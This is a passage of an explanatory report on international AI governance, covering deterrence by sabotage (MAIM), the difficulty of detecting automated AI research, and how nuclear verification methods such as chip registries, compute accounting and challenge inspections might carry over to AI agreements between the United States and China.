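Outsiders also need access to a model to run a benchmark on it. For an internal model, they have only the scores the developer chooses to publish. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report scores on tests of programming and AI research after every major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. They also suggest that companies disclose what share of their internal inference runs on internal models, because a rising share could mean that AI is taking over more of the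 research. But a developer that wanted to look weaker could lower its scores by allowing its model fewer attempts. The strongest models may also soon score so high on the existing tests that the scores no longer distinguish them.

### The dispute over deterrence by sabotage

These difficulties matter most if governments may attack each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work. The sabotage would start with covert hacking and, if necessary, escalate to missile strikes on data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction,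 in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each can destroy the other.

For this to work, states must be able to tell when a rival is getting close, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they can. A leading project needs huge data centers, and putting one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building it normally. Satellites could easily spot a government compound full of AI chips in the desert. Spies could learn what happens inside by hacking the developers' phones or workplace chats, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider this enough for most companies. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

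Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. If thousands of copies of an AI system that was good at this research sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of development into a year. Hendrycks has proposed making such a recursion a red line, a step that would justify sabotage.

Jason Ross Arnold replies in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centers are unreliable measures of progress. He points to R1, whose developers credited much of its success to better algorithms. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and a state would have to watch many laboratories at once. Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence,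 and attack, or that it might miss a new model design altogether. Spying could also raise tensions, because an agency that can monitor a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) focuses on the red line, arguing that it is hard to say when a recursion has begun because companies already use AI for part of their research and that part grows gradually. By the time AI does all the research, there may be little time left to respond. MIRI adds that developers themselves have trouble predicting a new model's abilities, which can keep improving after training. It also considers the demand for inspections circular, because the threat is supposed to secure inspections, but a state would need inspections to know when to carry it out. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place, which outsiders can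 monitor more easily. This would mean giving up, or at least delaying, some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They accept that poor visibility could push states into attacking too early or by mistake, and argue that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce this danger. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit. Finally, they cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would be enough time to disrupt it.

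Hendrycks and Khoja argue convincingly that a threat can deter a state without being precise, but the state making the threat still has to notice when the other side has gone too far. Unlike the collapse of a power grid, a model doing research inside a company has no obvious outward effect. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on spying, and eventually inspections, to detect such research. The Mythos leak supports their view that AI companies guard their secrets poorly, but public evidence cannot show how much intelligence agencies learn.

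A recursion that lasts months gives rivals time to act only if they discover it early. If research moved ten times faster than before, 25 months of progress at the old pace would happen during Buck's 2.5-month information gap, and almost six years of progress would happen in the seven months that separated GPT-4's main training from its release.

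## Which nuclear monitoring practices carry over to AI

Much of the thinking about the AI inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja want comes from Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification. The study covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on the American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. For each of these three kinds of agreement, the strongest monitoring system had no known major failure, but it also faced few known attempts at serious cheating.

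Nuclear monitoring systems grew out of more limited ones. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker therefore suggests starting with a limited system for AI chips and expanding it when governments are willing. Researchers would also have to find affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them.

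### Non-interference with satellites

In SALT I, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that better satellites made this agreement possible. Similar talks had failed in 1964, when neither side could monitor the other well enough without inspectors.

An AI agreement could copy the promise not to interfere with satellite monitoring, so that neither state would jam satellites or hide cooling towers and substations from them. The promise would now have to cover commercial satellites too, because they provide most of the public evidence about data centers. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives satellites the supporting role of detecting sites that states leave out of their declarations.

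It would also be hard to tell concealment from ordinary design. In the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union complained about shelters the United States put over missile silos during construction. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather, but later made them smaller. Similarly, a state could point out that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, even though Amazon isn't trying to conceal its data centers.

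### Declarations and inspections

States could declare their AI work much as they declare nuclear material to the IAEA. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of compute before it starts. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start counting the chips in declared data centers immediately if governments let them in.

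To check what the chips have been doing, Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting. The operator lists every job, inspectors confirm a sample, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. In 90 days, a data center with 100,000 H100s has

100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours

A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 35 million chip-hours at 40 percent of peak speed. To rule out such a run at the data center, inspectors would have to account for at least 84 percent of its chip-hours. If a developer could spread the run over ten such data centers, inspectors would have to account for more than 98 percent of the chip-hours.

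The IAEA has a similar problem at large reprocessing plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors would confirm declared jobs by rerunning parts of them on computers that both states trust. Scher and Thiergart call such computers "a tall order".

### Chip registries

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a registry that would give every advanced chip a unique number and record who holds it. Auditors would check chips at random, and only states that accepted inspections could import the chips. Belfield notes that each type of dual-use nuclear equipment under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only 1 to 3 companies.

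Random audits can be small. If 0.25 percent of all registered chips have disappeared, the chance that a random sample of 1,200 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.9975^1,200 ≈ 95 percent

This is true whether the registry lists one million chips or 200 million. But the auditors would need access to any chip they drew, and they could never draw an unregistered chip. Offering imported chips would also give less leverage over China as it makes more of its own.

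### Seals and cameras

Cameras at a data center could show that nobody had removed its chips. As in Iran, a gap in the recordings would break the continuity of knowledge, and inspectors would have to count the chips again.

Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server would send a chip a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from a different computer.

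A camera cannot record what a chip computes, but inspectors could limit what the chip can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. In the earlier example, ordinary training needed 50,000 times as much traffic as inference, so the slow link would allow inference but block ordinary training. The method would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see the operator's code. Distributed training weakens the method because it needs much less traffic.

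### Challenge inspections

An AI agreement could also allow short-notice visits to suspicious sites, as the Additional Protocol does. In Daley's imagined agreement, a joint technical body would request access when a state's records did not match its chip inventory.

Delay would do more harm in AI monitoring than in nuclear monitoring. Inspectors who arrive late may still find and measure separated plutonium, but a developer can send a copy of a finished model elsewhere in minutes. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance.

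The parties would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In the 1963 dispute over how many test-ban inspections to allow, neither side based its number on a seismological calculation. Daley expects similar disputes over how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly.

### Several independent sources

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) recommends cross-checking several kinds of information about AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear programs. Several of the 24 IAEA tools it examines do not depend on measuring radiation. One is a database that automatically collects public information twice a day and labels it by country and facility for analysts to check.

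Krawec considers a similar database for AI highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Like Epoch AI's list of data centers, it would probably be biased toward more open countries. Krawec considers voluntary reports from developers moderately feasible, but thinks compulsory lists of all the hardware in a data center are unlikely soon because no international body could demand them.

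Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of verification in 2025, for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their work | Unsolved technical problems; chip suppliers may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
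| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total computation | Inspectors need separate, trusted computers to check declared jobs |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

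Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify an agreement by itself if states fully developed it. Suppose that each has only a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and that all six are independent. Together they would catch

1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98 percent

The first three layers monitor chips that inspectors already know about. Only the last three would help detect a hidden data center, so the figure falls to about 88 percent in that case. It would be even lower if the project employed a small, loyal staff, because that would weaken all three of the remaining layers.

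### How long it would take

*Verification for International AI Governance* found that states could already use existing hardware to verify some agreements, such as those for a joint research project or a transfer of chips, provided the sender accepts some risk of misuse. Some leading chips also support confidential computing, which lets a program process data without revealing it to the people running the program. This could help inspectors check some AI work fairly soon, but states cannot yet reliably verify rules about what data centers compute.

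| Measure | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras in declared data centers | Immediately, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Public database of AI information | Within about a year | Krawec |
| Verification devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| One type of secure processor added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
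| Verified rules for AI in data centers | A few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| New features inside chips | Several years before enough chips have them | Harack and colleagues |

The estimate of several months looks optimistic for devices that must withstand a determined government. Baker and colleagues give no dates for their hardware layers and expect violators could get around these layers until research advances substantially. By comparison, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the network that monitors the nuclear test ban.

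### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections strong enough to prove compliance often reveal other military secrets. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq resisted inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces. He had no nuclear program left to hide there, but the United States was trying to overthrow him, and inspectors could have learned how his guards protected him.

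In Coe and Vaynman's model, the chance that a secret arms program comes to light in a given period is

λ + τ × (1 − λ)

where λ is the chance that the program succeeds and τ is the chance that monitoring detects it. If λ is 10 percent and τ is 20 percent, the total is 28 percent. Inspections that raise τ to 80 percent raise the total to 82 percent, but they may also weaken the inspected state in a war. If no level of access satisfies both sides, they will not reach an agreement.

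The model assumes that everyone learns of a weapons program once it succeeds. But a developer can keep a successful AI system secret, so the chance of exposure would fall to τ alone, and inspectors would need more access to achieve the same result.

Daley gives other reasons why the problem may be worse for AI. The same chips may serve customers, researchers, spies and soldiers, so an inspector who checks a training run could learn how a company builds its best models or how much computing power the army can use. Even a series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. A rival could store the reports and analyze them later with better AI. States would therefore want to share less, which would leave more doubt and lead the other side to demand more access.

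American negotiators worked around a similar problem in the 1980s, during talks on banning intermediate-range missiles. They first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but realized they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. They then devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

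Harack and colleagues propose doing something similar for AI with verification hardware:

1. A device on the data center's network calculates a digital fingerprint of the traffic. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the data, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it.
2. The operator keeps the data and gives inspectors only the fingerprints.
3. Later the operator sends the encrypted data to a neutral data center that both states have built and guard together.
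4. Computers there compare the data with the fingerprints, run the inspecting state's secret tests, and release only the results.

Confidential computing could produce the fingerprints on the AI chips themselves, but nobody can fully check the structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so a state might suspect that its rival had built in a secret way to read the data. Network devices can use older, simpler chips that the two states could make together. Harack and colleagues also advise governments not to put AI data centers next to secret military equipment, so that inspectors can visit the data centers without seeing the equipment.

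Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check exactly what information leaves the building. Researchers have reduced information leaks in six small verification tasks, but Daley considers this unproven against a hostile government.

### Critics of the nuclear comparison

The critics in AI Frontiers who compared nuclear controls to an export cartel also argue that nuclear weapons have an all-or-nothing value, since even one old bomb changes a state's position, while AI becomes more useful gradually. They would rather model AI governance on bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Their arguments are strongest against attempts to keep other countries from getting AI. Two states that both have advanced AI could still inspect each other's data centers.

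Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works on early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of the analyses stress its limits. They point out that software changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and governments disagree about the danger.

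Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because the comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides examples of failed policies to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so unsurprisingly most of them presented that history as useful.

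### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, this promised to end a two-year break in direct talks on AI safety. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommended limiting the talks to exchanging technical advice and leaving out export controls.

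In September, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced that their AI dialogue would cover risks and benefits and that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text uses the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions declarations, inspections or any other monitoring.

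After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would also be unusually hard to verify. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious effort, states would have only a limited ability to check compliance with rules for AI in weapons, because inspectors would have to examine some of the most secret equipment a military owns.
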